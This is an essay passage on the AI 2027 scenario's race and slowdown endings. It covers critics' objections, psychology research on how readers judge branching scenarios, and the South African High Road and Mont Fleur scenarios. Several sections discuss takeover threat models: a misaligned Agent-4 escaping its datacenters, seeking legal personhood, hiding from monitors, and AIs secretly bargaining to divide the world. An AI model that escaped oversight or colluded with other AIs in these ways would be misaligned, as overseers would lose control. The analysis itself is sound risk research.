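| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Racing scores higher whatever the rival does, so both race, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Only the order of the numbers matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because they think racing carries much larger risks than its supporters admit, including for the winner. If those risks reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, holding back becomes the better reply to a rival that holds back, while racing remains the better reply to one that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they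 find such certainty implausible and argue that one country can influence what the other does. If they are right, the committee needs a view about China's response before it can compare its own two options, and *AI 2027* gives readers one guess about that response for each option.

Harms is more pessimistic about a slowdown by one country. He expects anyone who stops and goes back to an older model to "get leapfrogged". If both sides paused, he thinks people who wanted to continue would take models to other countries and start again there. He also expects both governments to do secret research while appearing to cooperate. He thinks only a global moratorium is likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve.

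This helps to explain why Harms calls the race ending the only realistic path presented. He is comparing the two endings and doesn't claim that no other future is possible. In the same response he writes that nobody associated with *AI 2027*, himself included, puts the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 95 percent. If humanity reached 2050 without handing the planet to AI or causing another huge disaster, he would expect it to be fairly safe. He therefore sees a long delay as a way out and wants people to push for it, though he thinks it unlikely. Neither ending of *AI 2027* contains a delay of more than a few months.

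The scenario's authors have since moved in this direction. In July 2026, according to Axios, Larsen called the current course a "really scary status quo" and described a plan that would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so". The plan aims to reduce problems including concentrated power and loss of control. A negotiated slowdown of that length adds a third act to the table, one that a committee at a single company can't choose.

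Harms also gives a reason to expect the slowdown to fail on its first day. He points out that Agent-4 will have read *AI 2027*, so it will know that a committee might shut it down and will prepare by escaping from its datacenters. In his version, a misalignment scandal leads Agent-4 to campaign for legal personhood, and countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia offer to host it in return for its help. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that their Agent-4 doesn't escape because it expects OpenBrain to keep trusting it with more responsibility, and because someone would probably notice an escape. But they concede that they could be wrong, partly because escaped copies would no longer need human approval to act. If Harms is right, the committee would have needed to act before it had any evidence.

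### More companies and less cooperative AIs

OpenBrain has no close American competitor in *AI 2027*. When critics questioned this, Scott Alexander replied that the intelligence explosion turns a small lead into a huge gap. Gatlen, in a response to the scenario, finds this inconsistent, because DeepCent stays close while Anthropic and Google DeepMind disappear from view. The story partly explains the difference, since DeepCent has stolen one of OpenBrain's models and has most of China's AI computing power behind it. But American rivals have advantages too. They can study OpenBrain's products and hire its staff, and companies like Google and Meta have enough political weight to resist a merger. Harms also expects the leading companies to stay close, because researchers change jobs and talk at parties.

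A vote at one company decides less when several companies are in the lead. The authors' 2026 scenario seems to account for this, since it gives OpenBrain two close American rivals.

A race might also be safer if several companies had comparable AIs. Sergey notes that in the race ending, all the copies of the most advanced AI are essentially identical, share a memory that humans can't read and work on one problem, while nobody else has anything comparable. He would rather have AIs with different training and goals, including some trained to look for deception and report it. When he wrote, four American companies had models at roughly the same level. Adding a Chinese company makes five, so a misaligned AI would have to hide from four others or persuade them to help.

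This could produce an ending in which companies race and still catch the misaligned system, but only if their AIs have different faults. Companies that use similar methods may well produce AIs with similar misalignments, and even AIs with different goals may prefer to divide the world between themselves, as they do in both endings.

Gatlen doubts that the two AIs could strike such a bargain. A weaker AI would struggle to check that a stronger one was building their joint successor honestly, and nobody knows how to merge two AIs' goals into one system. He also considers a cruder bargain, in which the AIs draw lots and the loser is deleted. Suppose open conflict had a 50 percent chance of destroying both AIs, a 40 percent chance of leaving the American one the winner, and a 10 percent chance of leaving the Chinese one the winner. A lottery with odds of 80 to 20 would double each AI's chance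 of winning, but no third party is strong enough to make the loser comply. In *AI 2027*, the two sides replace their chips gradually and in step, so that neither gains by cheating halfway. This guards better against broken promises than against a dishonestly designed successor. If these bargains tend to fail, both endings leave out a fight between the AIs, which people may not survive even if one of the AIs is on their side.

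Gatlen also suggests that racing could lead to a slowdown. Like OpenBrain, Agent-4 is building a successor that may not share its goals. He gives a 21.3 percent chance that Agent-4 would be satisfied after one month that it had solved this problem. If it weren't, he gives a 58.2 percent chance that it would stall for three months or more. Multiplying 0.787 by 0.582 gives about 46 percent, so by his guesses a vote to race has nearly an even chance of leading to a delay almost as long as the one in the slowdown ending. His figures are too precise for guesses, but the possibility deserves attention. The delay might not help, though, since Agent-4 would be using it to make its successor loyal to itself.

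### Outcomes that the vote does not decide

Some futures don't fit into the table, because the committee's choice has little to do with them. The most important may be that the intelligence explosion doesn't happen on anything like this schedule. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. According to dkalish's summary in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because industries have to reorganise before they benefit. They don't rule out superintelligence eventually, but they deny that a more capable AI automatically gains power, since institutions and rules determine what people let it do.

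Lifland debated Kapoor in May 2025 and conceded that this slower future was plausible, though he thought rapid progress much more likely. Both wanted governments to require more openness about what AI systems can do and to prepare for shocks such as job losses. But Kapoor expected monitoring AI to remain useful work for humans, while Lifland expected AIs to take it over after a brief period.

The AI Futures Project also allows for slower progress, though not over decades. In a box on uncertainty, it says that the advances it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. At the slow end, a year of advances would take five years, and a two-month lead would no longer force a committee to decide within days. If AI spreads over decades, the October vote becomes one safety decision among hundreds, many of which governments and companies could later reverse.

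Gradual disempowerment is an outcome in which people lose control without any AI rebelling. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes Kulveit and colleagues' version, in which AIs replace workers and then the people who make economic decisions, AI-generated material comes to dominate culture, and AIs run the state with little democratic participation. At each step, handing over a little more control may make sense for whoever does it.

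This is a problem for the column headed "Alignment succeeds in time", because the AIs in such a story can do exactly what individuals ask. The slowdown ending already includes many elements of such a story. By 2029 most people live on a basic income or in makeshift government jobs, AIs manage much of the government, and citizens consult a superintelligent adviser on their phones about life decisions. Some characters worry that such a persuasive adviser would really be choosing humanity's future. Kokotajlo and Lifland nonetheless expect the long-run result to be very good for most people by the standards of 2025. A reader who shares Kulveit and colleagues' worry could read the same events as a defeat for humanity.

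Jedlička thinks the gradual stories are too smooth because they include feedback that makes the risks worse but none that checks them. In these stories, people lose their influence without organising against it. He expects resistance and conflict, which could reverse a trend or redirect it. He also argues that the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will.

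In *AI 2027*, many legislators say that stopping AI is their top priority, but in the slowdown ending Congress manages only a few payments to displaced workers. The scenario has no ending in which Congress stops OpenBrain, though that seems no stranger than several events it does include.

The story raises the possibility of war over Taiwan and then drops it. Chinese officials discuss a blockade or an invasion as early as 2026, and by August 2027 hawks are urging action against the island, which makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips. Harms thought a blockade by then "decently likely" and could imagine it growing into a nuclear war. A blockade alone could cut off the supply of chips and force a slowdown that nobody had voted for.

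The vote also doesn't determine whether criminals or terrorists misuse AI. In July 2027, an outside evaluator finds that a modified version of OpenBrain's public model is alarmingly good at helping amateurs with biological weapons. The danger stays contained because the model runs only on OpenBrain's servers. Harms predicts that other companies will give away models comparable to OpenBrain's earlier ones within a few months. If that continued as models improved, much of the risk would remain even if the committee locked up every system it owned.

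Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish five catastrophic risks, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. The comparison below relates each risk to the two endings.

| Risk | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Happens | Avoided |
| Misuse of aligned AI by a few people | Ruled out, since the AI is misaligned | Left open |
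| War to stop a rival from getting AI | Avoided | Considered, then avoided |
| Many smaller disruptions leading to collapse | Doesn't happen | Doesn't happen |
| Gradual takeover by aligned AI | Ruled out, since the AI is misaligned | Touched on |

They argue that these five risks rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 41 percent, and removing takeover by misaligned AI would lower it only to 34 percent. That improvement is much smaller than the one between the two endings. It would be larger for anyone who thinks misaligned AI is by far the most likely of the five, as the scenario's writers probably do.

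### When leaving an outcome out is misleading

No story could include all this. Four yes-or-no questions (race or slow down, alignment or not, China ahead or not, war or not) produce 16 endings, and writing them all at the level of detail that makes *AI 2027* useful would fill a long book. The authors never claimed their scenario was complete. They offered prizes for alternatives and suggested that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic might sketch their own idea of success in ten pages.

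The invitation drew substantial replies. Harms wrote that he was responding to the authors' request for alternatives, and he went through the story month by month, saying where he expected events to differ. Gatlen built on some of Harms's points. Neither reply is a finished ending, and Sergey asks for the story of a Chinese victory but does not write it. Naming a missing ending is much easier than working one out in detail, which partly excuses the authors for writing only two.

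Whether an omission misleads depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader who wants to learn how a company could lose control of its AI without noticing needs only the race ending, so leaving out Taiwan does no harm. A reader who wants to know which choice is better can also ignore anything that is equally likely after both. In the illustration above, a 20 percent chance of a ruinous war after either choice would lower the chance of a good outcome from 20 to 16 percent for racing and from 35 to 28 percent for slowing down, which would still be ahead. But if racing made China more likely to attack, the comparison would have to include the war.

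A comparison of racing and slowing down should always include a slowdown that fails, because omitting it makes the benefit of slowing down look far too large. It should also include a rival's victory, which can make racing the better choice. Leaving these outcomes out would be an ordinary choice about what to cover if *AI 2027* took no position on the vote. But its authors think slowing down is better than racing, and readers can't check that claim by comparing the two endings. The claim may well be right, but supporting it requires estimates of how often each choice succeeds and fails.

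Some evidence of that kind may already exist. Harms asked Kokotajlo to compile statistics on how the tabletop exercises behind the scenario ended. The results would depend on the players and the rules as much as on how the real world works, and about 25 games are too few for precise percentages. But they could still show whether players who slowed down usually kept control, and how often someone else overtook them.

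## How readers turn two branches into probabilities and options

*AI 2027* does not estimate how often a vote to race or to slow down would end well, so readers have to supply those probabilities. They also have to decide which events in the story someone could bring about on purpose. A few readers have written down their conclusions, and psychologists have run experiments on simpler versions of both problems.

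### Responses from readers

Sergey published *LessDoom* the day after the scenario came out, so he was mostly predicting how other people would read it. In his summary of the endings, people either do what the scenario's authors broadly think is right and get "abundance and democracy everywhere", or do what the authors think is wrong and everyone dies. He expected most readers to ignore the disclaimers and see "a serious policy endorsement". He himself argued against the slowdown ending much as one argues against a proposal.

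Another early reader had finished both endings and quoted the disclaimers back to the team. This reader asked for a second good ending, with the same technical assumptions as the race ending, in which executives and policymakers did what the authors would recommend. The reader understood from the disclaimers that the slowdown ending was not advice, but still wanted advice and had found very little in the story.

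A member of the team replied that they had tried to write such an ending. In it, the leading American and Chinese projects would both stop after clear evidence of misalignment, and the two countries would sign a treaty to pause, enforced by controls on computing power. Researchers would then work on alignment for one to 20 years, or longer. The team found it hard to make this feel realistic. The reader answered that big changes of strategy sound unrealistic even when they aren't, and that people would have laughed at anyone who predicted that the next Soviet leader would let the republics leave.

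The exchange shows one reason a scenario might leave out an option. *AI 2027* omits the long treaty at least partly because it made an unconvincing story, which is only weak evidence that governments couldn't agree to one. Someone who treats the two endings as the full list of options has no way of knowing why the treaty was left out. The reader suggested a simple fix, which was to outline the treaty in the disclaimer.

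Someone else asked what an average person should do if all the scenario's premises were true. They suggested continuing to invest in the AI chipmaker Nvidia, and considering a move to the United States because it plays a decisive role in both endings. They also suggested publicising *AI 2027* so that politicians could apply more pressure "to reach the slowdown timeline". That phrase treats the whole ending as something pressure can bring about, but political pressure could at most produce the vote and perhaps some of the later decisions. The United States is decisive in both endings because the same people wrote them from the same premises, so having two endings adds almost no support for moving beyond what either gives alone.

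In a question session with the team, one participant asked what it would take for them to call publicly for a pause. Most people this participant knew who took the scenario seriously had reacted with "hopeless, inert despair". A team member answered that they might agree, depending on what "pause" meant, and gave the slowdown ending as an example of what they had in mind. Readers who use the ending to illustrate a policy are therefore doing what the team itself did. Other participants raised possibilities outside the two endings unprompted. One asked whether international political action could halt the race instead of a decision inside the leading company, and another asked what would happen if the money ran out.

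Some people know the scenario only from summaries. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, retells it in about two pages and describes 2027 as ending "with a choice that determines humanity's future". OpenBrain's leaders can "shut down and lose the race to China" or continue and risk losing control. In the original, people discuss five courses of action before the vote, but the chapter presents only two. It also treats losing to China as certain if the company stops, but losing control as only a risk if it continues. In the original's slowdown ending, OpenBrain slows down and still ends up ahead.

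Grey and Segerie accurately report that *AI 2027* doesn't recommend its slowdown ending as a strategy and that almost everything has to go right in it. But they also write that the pause sets off "unprecedented international cooperation" because both superpowers recognise the danger. In *AI 2027*, the American president decides to race four months after the vote, and the later treaty hides a private bargain between two AIs. A summary can therefore keep the warning and still make the ending look more like a workable policy than it was.

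This evidence is anecdotal. People who post comments or write textbooks are unusual readers, and none of those above gave a probability for either ending. People also saw AI as a choice between fast and slow before the scenario existed. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They identified three debates that shape how people understand AI: how developers create it, what kind of mind it has, and how people ought to use it. A central question in the third was whether to slow development down or speed it up. Their data end in 2024, so some readers of *AI 2027* probably already thought in terms of this choice. They also point out that nuanced positions are difficult to promote when people default to particular frames.

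### What probabilities the authors hold

The team considered the race ending more plausible, but *AI 2027* gives no percentage for either ending. In the question session, one participant said that "many people like Scott [Alexander] or Daniel [Kokotajlo]" put the probability of doom at 20 to 70 percent. That figure is second-hand, and "doom" covers many futures besides the one in the race ending. If the range is about right, though, a reader who concludes that disaster is about 50 percent likely is within the spread of the writers' own views.

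If Lifland's 10 or 20 percent for the AI's specific goals refers to Agent-4, which both endings share, the two endings as written have at most a 20 percent chance combined, and presumably far less once their other details are counted. A reader who divides 100 percent between them greatly overestimates the probability of these specific stories, though the same split may be only slightly wrong for the kinds of future they represent.

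### Lists with missing branches

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied what people do when a list of possibilities is incomplete. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong into branches. One version of their tree for a car that fails to start had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car not starting and divided them among the branches.

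A separate group of mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches. They should have put every case from the missing branches under "all other problems", but that category grew only half as much as it should have. People who weren't mechanics did considerably worse. The table below uses invented numbers to show what half as much means.

| | Full tree | Three branches removed, fully corrected | Three branches removed, half corrected |
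|---|---|---|---|
| The three branches that are later removed | 40 | not shown | not shown |
| The three named branches that stay | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| All other problems | 10 | 50 | 30 |

In this example, people blame whichever causes are on the page for 20 cases they would otherwise have blamed on something else.

In one experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased by a shortened tree, but they still failed to correct completely for the shortening.

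Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three of the explanations psychologists have proposed for the effect. The availability explanation is that people don't think of causes they aren't shown. The ambiguity explanation is that people aren't sure where a cause belongs, so they may put some of the missing causes into the remaining branches. The credibility explanation is that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included what matters. They varied how believable the tree's cover story was, and separately had people come up with causes themselves.

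The best way for *AI 2027* to get readers to consider other futures depends on why they neglect them. If readers can't think of any others, naming a few would help. If they neglect them because a team with a good forecasting record chose these two, they are making a reasonable inference, and the remedy is for the team to explain how it chose. The team wrote the slowdown ending because it wanted a hopeful one, and readers who trust its forecasts would probably assume a different reason.

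The fault-tree experiment shows that the two groups of mechanics gave inconsistent answers, but finding out which tree led to more accurate ones would take statistics on real breakdowns. More branches are not necessarily better. Someone who gives every listed disaster at least a 1 percent chance, and then reads a list of 100 independent ones, must accept at least a 63 percent chance that one or more will happen (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A scenario with ten dark endings could therefore make readers too fearful, just as a scenario with a single bright ending could make them too confident.

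### The pull towards equal shares

The mechanics knew something about cars, but people who know very little about a subject tend to give every possibility an equal probability. Their answer then depends on how many possibilities they have in mind, an effect called partition dependence. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, produced it with small changes in the wording of questions about the same event. Asking how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week brings two possibilities to mind, so an equal share is 1/2. Asking how likely it is that the hottest day next week will be Sunday brings all seven days to mind, so an equal share is 1/7.

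The differences were large, though the groups were small. Among 94 people who answered three such questions, 49 percent of answers to the list wording equaled one divided by the number of items on the list, compared with 19 percent of answers to the yes-or-no wording. Another 73 people read part of a recommendation letter and then estimated the chance that a job applicant would get an offer. The median estimate was 40 percent with the yes-or-no wording and 23 percent with the list wording, so the wording still had an effect when people had some information.

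The effect can also push an estimate up. Fox and Rottenstreich asked 42 people how likely it was that the warmest day of the week would fall between Monday and Friday. Dividing the probability equally among the seven days gives 5/7, instead of the 1/2 that comes from dividing it equally between yes and no. The average answer was 72 percent with the list wording and 61 percent without it.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, studied the professional practice in which an analyst gives an expert a set of events and asks for the probability of each. They found a systematic bias towards equal probabilities for whatever events the analyst had listed. They suggest that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know.

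Much of psychology from that period has not held up well, so a replication is useful. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 American adults, updating some details and preregistering their analysis. They called the result a mostly successful replication. Of eleven comparisons with the original effects, one was consistent in size, seven showed a smaller effect, and three showed no effect.

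Their averages give a rough estimate of how strong the pull is. If each answer is a mixture of a person's own estimate and an equal share, and the two randomly chosen groups would have had the same estimates on average, then the weight on the equal share is the gap between the groups' average answers divided by the gap between their equal shares. For the job applicant, the equal shares were 50 and 10 percent, so the weight is (59.9 − 47.5) / (50 − 10) = 0.31.

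| Question | Equal share (yes-or-no wording / list wording) | Average answer (yes-or-no / list) | Implied weight on the equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Sunday be the hottest day? | 50% / 14% | 31.9% / 26.7% | 15% |
| Will Michigan win its seven-team lacrosse league? | 50% / 14% | 27.7% / 25.1% | 8% |
| Will IBM rise most of 30 stocks? | 50% / 3% | 19.8% / 18.0% | 4% |
| Will the warmest day be a weekday? | 50% / 71% | 56.8% / 66.9% | 47% |
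| Will the applicant get an offer? | 50% / 10% | 59.9% / 47.5% | 31% |

The mixture simplifies the published account, and the weights for lacrosse and IBM are based on small differences in the averages that could be due to chance. Still, a weight of one half looks like the top of the range, and 5 to 30 percent looks more typical.

The next table applies the same mixture to a scenario reader who would give some outcome a 20 percent chance without seeing a list. It shows the probability that reader would give after seeing the outcome as one of two, five or ten branches.

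| Weight on the equal share | Two branches | Five branches | Ten branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 20% | 15% |
| 30% | 29% | 20% | 17% |
| 10% | 23% | 20% | 19% |

For example, if a reader would have put an outcome at 20 percent and gives half the weight to an equal share, two branches raise the estimate to 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 35 percent. With five branches the estimate stays at 20 percent, because an equal share of five is also 20 percent. An outcome that the reader would have put at 5 percent rises to 12.5 percent in a list of five.

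The two endings of *AI 2027* pull readers towards an even split, so the direction of the shift depends on a reader's starting estimate. If the even split gets half the weight, someone who agrees with the authors and puts the race ending at 80 percent and the slowdown ending at 20 moves to 65 and 35. Someone who puts AI disaster at 5 percent moves up to 27.5. Presenting two endings side by side should therefore make pessimists more hopeful and optimists more worried. If a reader keeps "something else" in mind as a third possibility, the equal share is 33 percent instead of 50, and the 20 percent estimate rises only to 27.

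The answers about the job applicant are a reason not to make too much of the number of branches. Ding and Feldman told people that 10 of 100 applicants would get offers, then showed them excerpts from a letter that described the applicant as cheerful, bright and hardworking, but somewhat set in her ways. The average estimate of her chance of an offer was 48 percent with one wording and 60 percent with the other. No group went without the letter, but a few words of praise seem to have done more than the wording to raise estimates above 10 percent. *AI 2027* describes each of its endings in much greater detail, and that detail may affect readers' probabilities more than the fork does.

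### From a possible outcome to an available option

Judging an ending likely is separate from judging that someone could choose it, and a reader can be wrong about one without being wrong about the other. A reader can think the slowdown ending improbable and still believe that the committee could choose it. The committee can choose how to vote, but the ending also depends on China's AI turning out to be misaligned and willing to bargain, which the committee can't choose.

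The experiments on wording mostly concern the first inference, because they ask about events people don't control, such as which day will be hottest. Fox and Rottenstreich also tested a choice, offering 144 people either 10 dollars for certain or 50 dollars if one named company's share price rose the most out of 30. The bet has the higher average payout only if the company's chance is above 20 percent, and if all 30 companies were equally likely, that chance would be about 3 percent. With the yes-or-no wording, 23 percent took the bet, compared with 11 percent for the list wording. Ding and Feldman found no such effect in a larger sample, where the figures were 21 and 24 percent, a slight difference in the opposite direction. A reviewer whose report appears with Espinosa (2025), *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, suggested that asking people to choose may give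 different results from other ways of measuring their beliefs. A format may therefore change what readers expect without much effect on their decisions.

Grouping can also affect decisions when people spread their choices across the groups they see. Ding and Feldman describe a study in which people picked sweets from three bowls that held four types between them. People tended to spread their choices across the bowls as well as across the types. One later attempt to repeat this failed and another succeeded. They also describe a hiring study in which applicants were grouped by a criterion such as nationality or university. People, including experienced human resources staff, chose a more varied set on whichever criterion defined the groups. Other research on allocation found weaker effects among people with relevant experience or strong preferences. By analogy, a foundation that sorts its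 grant applications under "race" and "slowdown" might divide its money more evenly between the two headings than if it had left the applications unsorted, but nobody has tested that.

The experiment closest in structure to a two-branch story comes from climate communication. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), some participants read a message written as if by a person or a child in the future, while a control group read none. All participants considered two futures, one in which society fails to act on climate change and one in which collective action succeeds. The messages seemed to widen the difference in how people judged the two futures. Among 1,654 participants, those who felt more positive about the successful future supported climate policy more (a coefficient of 0.62), and those who felt more positive about the failed one supported it less (−0.22). Support was also correlated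 with how likely people thought each future was.

This suggests that an appealing good ending in *AI 2027* could matter more for policy support than a horrifying bad one. But the coefficients show only that these attitudes occur together, not that one causes the other. People who already favour climate policy may like the future in which it works. After controlling for feelings and perceived likelihoods, the child's message had a small negative association with policy support (−0.18), so the messages did not push support in only one direction.

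A story can also make a risk feel closer without changing what people want done about it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories with an AI about their own lives under different policy futures. The topics were science funding and satellite cybersecurity. Compared with reading a short standard description, writing the story made the risk feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations in the two topics, which are modest but clear shifts. Policy attitudes shifted by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but by 0.16 for science funding, where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero when the story was compared with unrelated writing. If the same is true of *AI 2027*, readers' fear after the race ending is a poor guide to which policies they will support.

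### Which findings should hold for a long story

Participants in most of these experiments answered short questions about things they had no reason to care about. Readers of *AI 2027* spend much longer with it, many of them know a lot about AI, and the text gives reasons for what happens. Readers also aren't asked to divide 100 cases among the items on a list.

The fault-tree result seems the most likely to carry over to scenario readers. The mechanics were experts and could see a branch marked "all other problems", yet they raised its probability by only half as much as they should have. A boxed disclaimer that the story is one of many possible futures serves the same purpose as that branch but is less prominent, so it probably won't do much better. Naming particular missing outcomes, such as a slowdown that fails, should help more.

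I expect the pull towards equal shares to be weaker for readers of AI scenarios, because many hold firm opinions before they start, and the replication found modest effects even on questions where people knew almost nothing. But giving a range instead of one number doesn't remove the pull. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave a lower and an upper probability, and the number of categories still affected their answers. So a reader who says "somewhere between 20 and 50 percent" may also have been pulled towards equal shares.

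There is too little evidence to predict whether readers will infer that the two branches are the only options. The disclaimers address this inference more directly than they address probabilities, but a reader can understand them and still think that racing and slowing down are the only options. The reader who asked for a better ending understood what the authors didn't recommend but had to ask what they did recommend.

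### An experiment that would settle it

No published experiment seems to have tested these effects on readers of *AI 2027* or any other AI scenario, though one would not be difficult to run. Participants would all read the same shortened version of the story up to the committee's vote, then be randomly assigned what to read next.

| Group | What they read after the vote | Disclaimers |
|---|---|---|
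| A | Nothing | Yes |
| B | The race ending | Yes |
| C | The slowdown ending | Yes |
| D | Both endings | Yes |
| E | Both endings | No |
| F | Both endings and a short one in which the slowdown fails | Yes |

Half of the people in groups D and E would read the race ending first, and the other half would read the slowdown ending first, in case the ending they read last influences them most. Group F would need to be split the same way.

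The questions afterwards should not list possible outcomes, because a list would create the effect they are supposed to measure. Participants should start with a blank page and write down everything the committee or the government could do. They would then estimate the chance that humans keep control of AI if the committee votes to slow down and, separately, the chance if it votes to continue. The difference between the two estimates is how much they think the vote changes that chance. The researchers should wait until after these estimates to ask whether the authors recommend the slowdown ending and which policies the participants themselves would support. Repeating the questions a month later would be useful, since people may remember the story for longer than the disclaimers.

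If two endings create a false dichotomy, group D should value the vote more highly and write down fewer options than group A, and group F should value the vote less than group D. If Lifland was right that a single ending would make the authors look too confident, group B should think the authors are surer of disaster than group D does. Testing this requires one more question. Sergey's prediction is the simplest to check. If he is right, most of group D will say that the authors recommend the slowdown ending, and the share who say so will be barely lower than in group E.

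Researchers would need about 250 people per group, or 1,500 in all, to reliably detect an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation, which is about what Ding and Feldman found for the hottest day. To learn whether disclaimers halve an effect of that size, they would have to compare one ending with two, each with and without disclaimers, using about 2,000 people in each of the four groups.

Paid participants who read a shortened text may respond differently from people who found *AI 2027* themselves and read it to the end. The scenario's website could provide a check, because readers there choose which ending to open. A short optional survey and a record of which ending each reader opened first, and whether they went back for the other, would show how many readers saw both branches.

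## The High Road and the Low Road in South Africa

In June 1986 Clem Sunter, an executive at the mining company Anglo American, told a conference in Durban that South Africa could take one of two roads in the 1990s. On the High Road, the white government would negotiate with its opponents and the country would become a growing democracy. On the Low Road, the government would hold on to power by force, and confrontation, isolation and ruin would follow. Sunter wanted people to choose the High Road, and he went on to present the choice to tens of thousands of them. In 1991 and 1992 a politically mixed group produced four more scenarios for the country's future at Mont Fleur, a conference centre outside Cape Town. Both sets of scenarios reached people who were making the decisions, which the experiments on wording could not do.

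### How Anglo American arrived at two roads

In the mid-1980s Anglo American made up roughly 54 percent of the value of the Johannesburg Stock Exchange, and taxes on its gold helped keep the apartheid government solvent. According to Ilbury's *Beyond the State*, the fullest account of the exercise, the company took up scenarios because its forecasts of metal prices kept failing. Ilbury is not a neutral source, since he has written a book with Sunter. Anglo American brought in Pierre Wack, a pioneer of scenario planning at the oil company Shell, and Sunter assembled teams in London and Johannesburg.

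The teams began with "rules of the game", conditions they expected to persist. The government would keep its military advantage, but urban violence would rise. South Africa would remain an industrial economy, and it could not satisfy foreign demands for a quick surrender of power. Apartheid laws would end because a complex economy could not function under them. The teams then named three key uncertainties: how those in power and their opponents would behave, which economic model the country would adopt, and how closely it would be tied to the rest of the world.

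If each uncertainty could go only two ways, there would be eight combinations. Sunter presented two, one where everything goes well and one where everything goes badly. The growth figures below come from *Scenarios of change in South Africa* (Galer, 2004), in which a former industrial scenario planner compares several such exercises.

| | High Road | Low Road |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Joint negotiation | Eventual confrontation |
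| Government | Small and decentralised | Centralised |
| Economy | Open | Controlled |
| Foreign sanctions | Minimal | Increasing |
| Growth | Nearly 10% a year by the mid-1990s | Faster at first, then stagnation |
| End point | "Winning nation" | "Fortress South Africa", then a "waste land" |

Sunter was open about wanting to persuade. In his 1987 book he wrote that fear of the Low Road would not be enough to move people, because in the short term it was the path they knew. The High Road took courage, so he ended with a "common vision" to make it attractive. South Africans would put the nation above its groups, negotiate with everyone willing, compete in the world economy, and set a target for income per head that only cooperation could reach. Galer points out that the two roads were options as well as scenarios. A company's scenarios normally describe conditions it has to cope with, but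 South Africans as a whole could influence which road they took.

### Who heard about the two roads

The Durban invitation came from Mangosuthu Buthelezi, chief minister of the KwaZulu homeland and founder of the Inkatha movement. More than twenty companies asked for briefings the next morning. By the time the book came out, Sunter's team had spoken to about 230 audiences, totalling 25,000 to 30,000 people. The book sold over 80,000 copies. Sunter also addressed the Afrikaner Broederbond, a secret society at the centre of the apartheid establishment, and senior security officers asked him to brief them.

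According to Ilbury, Sunter briefed President P.W. Botha and his cabinet in November 1986. Galer says he spoke that month to senior politicians of the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement. Both versions rest on what Sunter said years later, and much of this history depends on his memory. The cabinet briefing is easier to believe, because the ANC was banned and much of its leadership was in exile, and in Ilbury's account its leaders watched the talk on video in Lusaka.

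Sunter also met Nelson Mandela in prison in early January 1990, by his own account in Daily Investor. He expected to discuss mining, but Mandela wanted to talk about how a country becomes a winning nation. The meeting shows how widely the scenarios had spread, but it took place only weeks before Mandela's release, so it can hardly have started the change of policy.

### Mont Fleur's three questions

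By 1991 the government had legalised the ANC and was negotiating with it. Pieter le Roux, an economist at the University of the Western Cape, had been asked to organise another conference on the economy, but proposed a scenario exercise instead. He and the political scientist Vincent Maphai put together a team of 22. Adam Kahane of Shell led the meetings, and a German foundation and a Swiss agency paid for them.

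The participants took part in a personal capacity. They included Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni from the ANC's economics department, an economist from the rival Pan Africanist Congress, a trade union official, and executives from the Chamber of Mines and large companies. Nobody came from Inkatha, which Kahane later called an unfortunate omission in his introduction to Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1992), which reprints the team's report.

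The team started with 30 stories, including revolution, right-wing revolts and free-market utopias. One participant suggested that the Chinese Red Army might help to liberate the country, but the others rejected this as implausible. An ANC member proposed "Growth through Repression", on the Chilean model, which started a discussion that would not have been possible in a normal left-wing party debate. Nine stories passed a check for plausibility and consistency, and the team reduced these to four by the end of its second meeting.

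Three yes-or-no questions, asked in order, distinguish the four scenarios. The last column uses an invented 70 percent chance of "yes" to each question, if all earlier answers were "yes".

| Question | Scenario if the answer is no | What happens | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do negotiations produce a settlement? | Ostrich | The government forms a "moderate alliance" without the liberation movements and represses the resistance | 30% |
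| Is the transition rapid and decisive? | Lame Duck | A long enforced coalition satisfies nobody, and investors wait | 21% |
| Are the new government's policies sustainable? | Icarus | A spending spree brings a boom, then economic collapse | 15% |
| (Yes to all three) | Flight of the Flamingos | Democracy, with growth that starts slowly and lasts | 34% |

The three questions give four outcomes rather than eight, because a "no" to any of them ends the sequence. Without a settlement, for example, there is no democratic government whose policies could be sustainable or unsustainable.

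### Failures that come after a settlement

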